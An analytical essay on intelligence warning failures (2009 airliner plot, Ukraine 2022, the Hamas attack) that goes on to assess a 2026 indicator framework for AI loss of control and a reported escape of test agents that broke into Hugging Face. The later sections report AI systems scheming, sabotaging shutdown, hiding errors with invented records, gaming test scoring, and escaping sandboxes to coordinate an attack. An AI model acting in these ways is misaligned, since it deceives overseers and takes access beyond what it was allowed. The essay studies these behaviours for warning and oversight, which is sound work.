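Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the attack. On 18 November Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the American embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, worried that extremists were influencing his son, who planned to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the Center decided they had only enough evidence to enter him in a general database of terrorist suspects. An official checking whether he had a visa left a letter out of his name, so the State Department thought he had no visa.

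The agencies also had reports about the Yemeni group's plans and about an unnamed Nigerian associated with Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American preacher who was planning attacks on the United States. Nobody connected these reports with the father's visit.

The White House (2010) concluded that this was not a failure to share information. Analysts at the CIA and the Center could see the relevant reports, and had given strategic warning that the Yemeni group might attack the United States. But no part of the government took responsibility for the reports about this threat and made sure somebody followed up every lead. The government also had no working process for checking what agencies had done.

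The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, including some failures to share information. The CIA did not circulate one key report until after the attack, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because of an error in her computer profile. The White House was therefore too quick to treat information sharing as a solved problem, although better sharing would not have helped the analysts who already had access.

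The committee likewise found that no agency thought it was responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The Center told the committee that no single body had "sole responsibility" for connecting the evidence. The Center's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. Its watchlisting staff processed the names they received but did not look for more evidence about those people. Two committee members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, had also taken part in the congressional inquiry into the 2001 attacks and thought this was essentially the same problem.

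A third review, the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), gave more weight to noise. The panel compared the case to Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor because the clues were scattered among thousands of messages a day. But it also thought analysts could have found the connection, and it described a watchlisting process in which "someone assumes that someone else took the hard substantive look".

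The CIA and the Center had overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed. But both were focused on the Yemeni group's threats to Americans in Yemen, so they were likely to miss the same thing. Chambliss and Burr thought overlap was useful but that one agency still needed to have final responsibility.

The watchlisting staff also asked whether the evidence met a fixed standard, instead of asking which precautions it justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people named in reports like the father's will carry a bomb onto an airliner. A thorough search at the airport costs $100 and finds the bomb half the time, and a bombing would cost $1 billion. Each search then prevents an average loss of $50,000, so it is worth doing even on very weak evidence. Banning someone from flying is more serious and needs stronger evidence. The government had a separate list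 for extra screening, but Abdulmutallab was not on it either.

After the attack, agencies nominated so many more people for watchlists that the Intelligence Community Review Panel feared the government was creating its own noise. The panel wanted one unit to work only on leads that pointed to the United States, and hoped that a new team at the Center would do this.

Divided responsibility fits this case best of the three explanations. Noise made the connection harder to find. Disbelief among leaders explains little, because no leader received a warning about Abdulmutallab and rejected it. The case also shows a weakness in the Commission's remedy. Congress had given the Center the main responsibility for terrorism analysis, but no one there was the case owner for a lead like this one.

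### Ukraine, 2022: one warning, several audiences

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of American and British warnings. The warnings went to many governments at once, so researchers can compare how those governments reacted.

The evidence that Russia would attack Ukraine was unusually good. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that American agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, and by October 2021 thought a major attack likely. Russian units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. Russia later moved medical supplies towards the border, including blood, which an exercise did not explain well. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, so journalists could follow it too.

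Forecasts of the invasion date were less reliable. Officials thought an invasion was likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Both dates passed without an attack. American analysts believed Putin would leave his decision until the last moment, which made any exact date doubtful.

The American and British governments accepted the warning, and the Baltic states had reached similar conclusions. Estonia's foreign intelligence service publicly judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February.

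French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up but thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It changed its mind only on the evening before the invasion, because of intelligence from allies. The French were right that Russia's losses would be heavy. By August 2023 American officials estimated that Russia had suffered 300,000 casualties, including 120,000 dead. But Putin's decision depended on the losses he expected, and he expected little resistance. Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. The French mistake was similar to the one American analysts had made about Egypt in 1973.

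Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Putin had not decided whether to invade and that thousands of scenarios were possible. American officials also thought Putin had not made a final decision, but they prepared for an invasion anyway. Kahl was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to be rescued. According to Nasha Niva, President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany both went to Moscow in February to try to dissuade Putin.

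Some Europeans also distrusted the source. Ikani points to the mistaken American intelligence about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier and to America's surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. She quotes a French insider saying that his colleagues considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". NDTV reports that many European officials also refused to believe a full-scale war could happen in Europe in the 21st century.

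Many of Ukraine's leaders were sceptical too. President Zelensky and his advisers thought that an invasion would be irrational and that Putin was probably bluffing. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Zelensky also feared that public alarm would damage the economy and make people flee, and in January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political objections held him back. When the invasion came, Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

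The warning still produced a substantial response. According to Gustafson and colleagues, it gave the United States and Britain time to send weapons, prepare the legal case for sanctions and press their allies to plan. Britain sent anti-tank missiles that proved important in the fighting. Both governments also published intelligence about Russia's plans, including its search for Ukrainian politicians to run a new government, to make Russia's denials less believable. None of this deterred Putin, but it helped Ukraine resist and the allies respond together.

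The same agencies were badly wrong about what would happen next. The Guardian's investigation, which the Taipei Times reprinted as *The Phone Call* (2026), drew on more than 100 interviews and found that the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had assumed a swift Russian victory. Some critics say this assumption delayed and reduced the supply of arms. The response threshold shows how it could have. Suppose weapons cost 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 20 billion, but only if Ukraine held out long enough to use them. A leader who thinks Ukraine has a 60% chance of holding out should send them whenever the chance of an invasion is above about 8%. A leader who thinks it has a 4% chance should not send them even if he is certain of an invasion, because on average they would prevent a loss of only 0.8 billion.

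The response to warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine strongly supports Betts's emphasis on disbelief. Noise explains less, because the French and Germans could see the build-up but doubted that Putin would invade. Divided responsibility does not explain their doubt.

The case also complicates two theories built on earlier failures. American and British leaders believed the warning before the invasion, so leaders do not always need a fresh disaster to be receptive. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had partly prepared them, however. Dahl thought prevention required both precise intelligence and receptive leaders. Here, leaders with similar intelligence differed widely in how receptive they were, which suggests that a more precise warning will not always make leaders listen.

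### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that controlled Gaza, launched a large assault on Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School summarise what Israel knew in a commentary for King's College London's intelligence studies centre, KCSI. Foreign partners had warned Israel to expect "something big" from Hamas soon. Israel's services had seen Hamas fly drones aggressively every day, rehearse assaults on replicas of Israeli bases and vehicles, and place men with explosives along the border. They also knew that Hamas intended to raid Israel and abduct people.

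By one account, senior intelligence officers disregarded such reports because they assumed Hamas would avoid any aggression that might provoke Israeli counterattacks. If this account is right, a fixed belief overrode good evidence, as the conception had in 1973. The conception at least included a condition that analysts could check, Egypt's air power. The assumption that Hamas was deterred is harder to test, because even if it were wrong, the border would stay quiet until the attack.

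Some of the evidence was also less useful than it now looks. Daily drone flights could not show which day an attack would come. The rehearsals were better evidence of what Hamas wanted to be able to do, but they might have continued for years without an attack. Together, the flights and rehearsals were a good strategic warning, which could have justified stronger defences along the border even without a date. Grønning and Stenslie do not report how often similar activity had led to nothing, which we would need to know to judge how much the analysts should have inferred about timing.

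Major General Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, admitted within days that "we failed to warn of the terror attack". On his account, this was an intelligence failure, because leaders had no warning to reject. He later blamed "systemic and broad" causes, which could mean that others shared responsibility but does not establish it.

The case therefore supports Wohlstetter's point about expectations more than her point about noise. It also supports Betts's emphasis on fixed beliefs, but not his view that political leaders are usually more to blame than analysts, because the people who reportedly dismissed the evidence were senior intelligence officers. This judgement is less certain than the one about 2009, which rests on three official reviews comparing what each agency knew and did.

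### Grading each part of a warning

Ikani grades three parts of a warning process separately to show which of them worked. The analytical grade depends on whether analysts judged the threat accurately and in time, the process grade on whether the warning reached the right people, and the political grade on whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do. Each part receives one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure.

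She tried the method on three cases, using 23 public records.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

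The American case shows why the separate grades are useful. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group, and in 2015 it told the NSA that the group was attacking the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The NSA told the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent called the DNC and asked for its cybersecurity team, but it did not have one, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was really from the FBI, and wrote a memo that alarmed nobody. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016. A month later WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. Calling this simply an intelligence failure might have led people to try to improve collection, even though collection had worked very well.

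In the British case, the analysts expected the wrong kind of pandemic. In 2018 the government's risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza 5 out of 5, but that of newly identified infectious diseases only 3. Britain had prepared for influenza, which people spread for a shorter time than Covid-19 and more often while they have symptoms, and for which adaptable antiviral drugs already existed. Schelling had described the same habit of preparing for a few familiar dangers.

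Ikani's scale has two weaknesses for studying the warning-response gap. The first is that leaders can earn the top political grade by understanding a warning and considering how to respond, even if they decide to do nothing. This is fair to analysts, who cannot make leaders act, but it means a warning may count as a success even when the government took no precautions. Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a full success, for example, because the Biden administration accepted it and could consider its options in time.

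The scale also has no obvious place for the main failure of 2009. Ikani lists unclear responsibility to act as a political failing, but this failure occurred among analysts and watchlisting staff, who each assumed that somebody else had investigated Abdulmutallab. An investigator could put it under process, although the reports had reached those staff. A separate grade for whether the warning had a case owner would make the problem easier to see.

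Ukraine raises a further difficulty because the same warning can succeed with some recipients and fail with others. *Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026) addresses this by applying the scale to NATO in three cases, the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine and the coup in Niger in 2023. In all three, Ikani found that NATO's decisive weakness was its failure to turn its members' differing views into an agreement it could act on. She recommends regularly practising how to handle such disagreements and preparing packages of responses in advance. Prepared responses would have helped the American domestic agencies in 2001. They would not by themselves settle a disagreement like the one between Washington and Paris, but governments might agree on a small precaution more readily than on a forecast.

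### What makes a warning persuasive

In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto also treat warning as persuasion, in which the listener's opinion of the person giving the warning can matter as much as the evidence. Ikani draws on their research to explain why the EU was surprised in Crimea.

In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. Early in 2014 the EU's consulate there reported suspicious troop movements. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, gave clear warnings to their EU counterparts, who considered both men hawks on Russia and dismissed the warnings as paranoid or politically motivated. Earlier alarms had caused some warning fatigue, and several countries wanted to protect their energy ties with Russia. Few outsiders expected an annexation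 either. In a survey of 905 scholars of international relations just before Russia intervened, only 14% thought it likely.

It can be reasonable to discount a hawk's warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawkish minister warns before 80% of attacks but also in 60% of crises that end peacefully. If his colleagues had put the chance of an attack at 5%, his warning should raise it only to about 7%. Suppose a more sceptical minister warns before 30% of attacks and in only 3% of peaceful crises. Her warning should raise the chance from 5% to about 34%, although she misses most attacks. But the hawk's colleagues would be wrong to ignore his evidence, such as the troop movements that the consulate had seen, because it did not depend on his reputation.

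Governments with a credibility problem can therefore try to show evidence that others can check. The United States and Britain did this in 2022, but it had limited effect on the French and Germans. Satellite photographs could prove that Russian troops were near the border, which nobody in Paris disputed, but not what Putin intended. The secret sources that revealed his intentions were the ones the Americans most needed to protect.

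Persuasion also has risks. Ikani notes that analysts may simplify their findings to win leaders over, and lose accuracy as a result. Warnings about Iraqi weapons that did not exist persuaded President George W. Bush and contributed to a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. That false alarm then made it harder to persuade Europeans in 2022. Gustafson and colleagues see a similar danger in the later practice of publishing intelligence about Russia in which analysts had only low or medium confidence. An official defended the practice, saying it was more important to speak before Putin acted. But if several of these forecasts prove wrong, people may distrust the next one even when the evidence is strong.

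In their book on recent cases, Grønning and Stenslie demand less of analysts than Grabo did. According to Proctor's (2025) review, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, they separate intelligence failures from policy failures and imply that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits. This division is sensible after the Iraq case, since a service that must convince leaders no matter what has a reason to overstate what it knows. Analysts are still responsible for being clear, and the book recommends giving warnings in separate reports so that they do not get lost in routine ones.

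Norway found a way to depend less on persuasion in a crisis. Its intelligence services warned that Russia was trying to obtain sensitive technology by buying companies, without having to predict which company would be next. Parliament responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene when such activities threatened national security. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop a Russian attempt to buy the manufacturer Bergen Engines, whose technology would have been valuable to Russia's military. Ministers still had to believe the threat was real and decide to act, but they already had the legal power to do so. Proctor sees this as evidence that strategic warning can be very effective, whereas most of the book's cases support Dahl's emphasis on tactical warning.

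## An indicator framework for AI loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed applying indications and warning to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the paper in February 2026. It lists seven behaviours to watch for and sets out a scale of warning levels. The three writers drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, and on two simulated crises. They concluded from the simulations that policymakers knew little about what losing control of an AI system could involve.

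In this framework, loss of control is a hypothetical state in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. A chatbot that breaks a rule does not meet this definition if its operator can still correct it or switch it off. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 used a much broader definition that included systems that behave contrary to human instructions.

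*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades loss-of-control events by severity. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The Institute's definition is closest to the strict form, but most of the behaviours it monitors would be deviations at worst.

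### The seven indicators

The Institute's indicators are behaviours that could signal progress towards a loss of control, such as resisting being switched off. As in the military method, an indication is an observed instance of an indicator, and the Institute includes instances from experiments as well as from real use. The report describes eleven groups of indications and labels each with the indicators it illustrates.

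| Indicator | Meaning | An indication from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to cooperate | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test. |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence, or situations with weak supervision | Models learned to target a small minority of susceptible users and behaved normally with the rest. |
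| Deception | Giving people false beliefs by misstating or omitting important facts | A coding assistant deleted a live database and invented over 4,000 user records to hide the loss. |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | One model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed | None of the eleven groups has this label. |
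| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere | A game-playing system learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when it moved. |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less truthful or less safe after release | Research suggested that safety training can wear off over repeated releases. |

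Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. Their labels do not quite support this, since none of the eleven groups of cases is labelled as an example of unauthorised resource acquisition. But some of the cases would fit that indicator, such as one in which a model recruited a human worker to pass a test meant to keep out robots.

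Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Military analysts looked for what the adversary did unprompted, whereas AI researchers often design experiments to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. The results show what a model can do in that situation, but not how often it will do so when customers use it. In the shutdown experiments, for example, sabotage became less common when the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, although some models still resisted.

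### From a laboratory test to repeated incidents

The scale runs from 0 to 5. "Real use" here replaces the paper's term "production", which means a system is working for customers or on live data.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
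| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that a rare behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
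| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued its own objectives with effects spreading across connected systems |

Suppose researchers run 200 trials in which they tell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to stop working. In 3 of them, it keeps working but reports that it has stopped. This is a Level 1 finding. A few months later, a company discovers that its bookkeeping agent has done the same thing once, which raises the level to 2. Then customers of five other companies report similar incidents, and the level rises to 3.

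The order could easily be different. If two more laboratories repeated the original result, several findings would point to the same indicator, which is enough for Level 2 without any incident in real use. The agent also avoided a shutdown and gave a false report, which fits two indicators, so someone could assign Level 3 after the first customer's complaint, or even after the laboratory test.

The level can also rise because people use AI more. If the agent ignores an instruction to stop once in every million tasks, a million tasks a month will produce about one incident and ten million will produce about ten. The total harm may well be ten times greater, which could justify a higher level, but the agent is no harder to control than before. Because the scale's criteria do not include the rate of incidents per task, a higher level could reflect either more use or an agent that has become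 harder to control.

### Which level had the world reached?

The February paper took no formal position on this, saying it was beyond the scope of the research. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents from that summer, in which AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. The rating applied to those incidents, not to AI as a whole. The Institute chose Level 2 because the behaviour had moved beyond the test environment and the incidents all involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

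The rating is difficult to reconcile with the published criteria. The Institute found three indicators in one of the cases: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The criteria list two indicators in the same system under Level 3 and three in a single case under Level 4. Many of the criteria are separated by semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough or several must be met together.

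The rating of the deleted database case depends on whether a level requires any one of its criteria or all of them. The paper identifies three indicators in that case, as well as concealment and real damage. If any one criterion is enough, this incident with a single coding assistant put the world at Level 4 in 2025, before the scale existed. If all the criteria must be met, the case was at Level 2 or 3, because such incidents were not widespread.

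Verma offered a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), saying that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test the database incident belongs below Level 4, since operators quickly contained it. The test is sensible, but the criteria for Level 4 do not mention reversibility, and a case can easily involve three indicators and measurable harm and still be reversible.

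### Are the indicators specific enough to count?

Two analysts looking at the same photograph would usually agree on whether a military indicator, such as bombers moving to a forward base, had occurred. Several of the AI indicators, however, require a judgement about why a system did something. A false statement may be deception or a mistake, and a model is "scheming" only if it has a hidden goal.

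Unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest to a military indicator, because computer logs can record unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission. Scheming is harder to detect. The framework lists missing or inconsistent records of a model's reasoning as a sign of it, but also cites research showing that models do not always disclose their reasoning. If well-behaved models leave such gaps as often as scheming ones do, a gap is not evidence of scheming.

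The framework's category of goal misgeneralisation is very broad. It includes AI-written code with security flaws, for which the paper cites a study that found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files, or over 900 files. If each one counts as an incident, incidents in real use are already widespread, which is one of the criteria for Level 4. But human programmers also write insecure code, and few people would call that a loss of control.

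The indicators overlap too. An agent that hides an error has deceived its operator, and the framework also lists concealing errors under self-preservation, so one event can produce several indicators, just as several intelligence reports can come from a single source. Suppose the chance of a serious problem is 1%, and each indicator is three times as likely to appear when there is one. Three independent indicators would raise the chance to about 21%, but three indicators from the same event would raise it to only about 3%.

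The Institute could check how far raters agree, as Ramsey and Boerner did for war indicators, by asking several people to assign levels to its cases independently. Observers already disagree about the summer's incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community has largely treated them as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They present their own view as a middle ground between the views of that community and those of cybersecurity specialists.

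### How many false alarms?

The Institute does not attach predictions to its levels. It does not say what is likely to follow Level 3, or how soon, so nobody can count false alarms until someone specifies an event and a time limit.

To illustrate the count with invented numbers, suppose a serious loss of control happens in one year out of 1,000, and analysts check at the start of each year which level the world has reached.

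| Level reached or passed | Share of years with an event | Share of other years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance of an event that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% | about 10 | about 5% |

Level 2 is useless as an alarm in this example because it is always on. The lowest levels would probably stay on in practice too. Researchers will not unpublish their findings, and the framework has no rule for lowering the level after a quiet period, so the world is unlikely ever to return to Level 0.

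A Level 3 warning would be a false alarm more than 99% of the time, but it could still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 500 billion, the response threshold is 0.2%, and the chance of an event at Level 3 is twice that. The study of warning fatigue suggests that leaders who expected a disaster to follow most alarms would soon stop listening. The Institute could make this less likely by publishing an expected false-alarm rate with each level.

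### Who has to act?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the scale to help governments and companies agree on responses before a crisis. They based it partly on the British terrorism threat levels, which security staff use to choose protective measures. But the AI scale describes only the danger at each level. It does not specify who declares a level, and no level requires a developer, a cloud company or a government to act.

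The paper also argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The 5% figure is not a response threshold, because making something a priority is not a specific action whose benefits and drawbacks can be compared. A company might reasonably add monitoring when the chance of harm is 0.1%, but withdraw a widely used product only when the chance is much higher.

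When the Institute rated the summer's incidents in August, it urged policymakers and developers to pay attention, ask questions and help clarify what had happened. That was reasonable advice while the facts were incomplete, but it was as vague as the FBI's call for vigilance in July 2001. The Institute cannot give orders, and in February it promised later publications on reducing the risk. It could still propose who should handle a case at each level and what they should do first. At Level 3, for example, a named manager at the developer might have to suspend the affected feature within a day.

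*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), had been more specific about who should act. It recommends that developers set up and rehearse procedures for escalating warnings, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. It asks governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who report dangers. However, the researchers found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute's scale could provide one if its levels were clearer, and RAND's list of actors could help fill the gaps in who is responsible for responding.

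Another proposal is a council to interpret the evidence, which a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency suggests in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The council would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals and what to do if it were true. It would set out the evidence for and against each scenario and recommend concrete steps. The council would be responsible for interpretation, but each step would still need someone with the authority to carry it out.

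There might be no useful response to some losses of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in defences that limit what an AI system could attack. This resembles Betts's advice to plan for warnings to fail.

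### Collecting the evidence

The Institute concentrated on interpreting evidence, while RAND also found problems with collecting it. Governments, developers and researchers disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best. They relied mainly on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models whose weights anyone can download were even harder to monitor, because users can modify and run them without supervision.

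In June 2026 Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, proposed collecting evidence from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave. They recommended three methods:

- Collect conversations with AI systems that users have published, and search them for deception and other worrying behaviour.
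- Look for unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers, including traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models.
- Compare an AI system's account of its work with what it actually did.

The first method is already in use on a fairly large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 published transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. The incidents occurred in real use, and a consistent pattern among them would meet one of the Institute's criteria for Level 3. But people choose which conversations to publish and are more likely to share strange ones, so 698 out of 183,000 is not an estimate of how often AI systems scheme.

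Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of the second method, finding unexpected connections, as low without regulatory access, although they write that none of the three methods needs the cooperation of leading AI companies or intelligence agencies. They note that the relevant traffic is visible to cloud companies but not to the people now monitoring AI safety. They also accept that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

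Their most useful addition to the Institute's framework is the point that, as agents prove reliable, operators check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. All seven of the Institute's indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, so an organisation could lose meaningful control in this way without triggering any of them. A company could measure this danger directly, for instance by recording how often its staff reject an agent's proposals and occasionally planting a mistake to see whether anyone notices.

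Bollinger and colleagues also stress that tests before release miss problems that arise in real organisations. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business responded to a routine request to fix a bug by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. AI companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

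### Where the military analogy is weak

Military indicators work because an attacker has to prepare. An army that intends to cross a canal must bring up bridges and ammunition, and its commander chooses a date. A loss of control may involve no such plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agents in the summer's incidents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, not pursuing any wider goal. If people hand over control gradually, there may be no day when an attack begins, and so no obvious deadline for responding.

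Evidence can mislead even when there is no human enemy. Some models act covertly less often when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a safety test 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. If a safe model would pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 9%. Corrective training can make the problem worse, because in some experiments it taught models to hide unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

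AI developers have a major advantage over military analysts because they can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, then change one detail and run it again. This lets them measure how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions, although real use may differ. Israeli analysts could not rerun the autumn of 1973 to see how often Egyptian troops would gather at the canal without attacking.

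They cannot measure how often that behaviour leads to disaster. Military analysts had real attacks to study, but Bollinger and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed a real loss-of-control incident of the kind they hope to detect, so there are no past cases against which to check an indicator. The false-alarm example assumed that such events happen in one year out of 1,000, which made the chance of an event at Level 4 about 5%. If they happened in one year out of 100, that chance would be about one in three, and if they happened in one year out of 100,000, it would be about one in 2,000.

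Officials may also have much less time to respond. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems can act faster than people can react, and that a system may already be in wide use by the time it reaches Level 4. If an incident unfolds in minutes, officials cannot wait for a committee to agree on the level, so they will need to authorise some responses in advance.

The developer also usually holds the best evidence, such as internal logs and records of how a model behaves in use, but its staff may still miss a problem. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that models in a cybersecurity test were colluding to cheat.

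Even a developer that notices a warning sign may have reasons to wait. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer 100 million and prevent a possible loss of 10 billion, of which the developer would bear 1 billion. Withdrawal is worthwhile for society when the chance of the loss is above 1%, but for the developer only when it is above 10%. Between those figures, a developer that correctly weighs its own interests will keep the model in use, even though withdrawing it would be better for society.

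Governments that delay mobilisation to save money face a similar temptation, but their intelligence analysts do not usually pay for the response. An AI company may collect the evidence, judge it and bear much of the cost of acting on it. It may still disclose bad news, as Anthropic did after finding some of the summer's incidents in a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. But outsiders cannot tell how much similar evidence other companies have missed or withheld, so a low warning level may mean only that few incidents have become public.

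## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the route from AI warning to decision

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that AI agents had broken into some of the computers that run its live service. It did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May.

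### What the two companies reported

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that took thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's monitoring software, which uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise, flagged the break-in. Staff closed the weak points, replaced the credentials and found no sign of tampering with the company's public models. They also changed the alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed their response. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved.

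OpenAI (2026) explained the intrusion on 21 July. It had been using ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never meant to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals. The models should have had no direct access to the internet, but they found a way out, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material related to the test, and broke in without being told to.

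OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. It then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

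### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates on which its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using the board in June. |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
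| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weak points they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
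| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared notes and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. |

The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to learn that it was responsible. OpenAI said in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems. KQED points out that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

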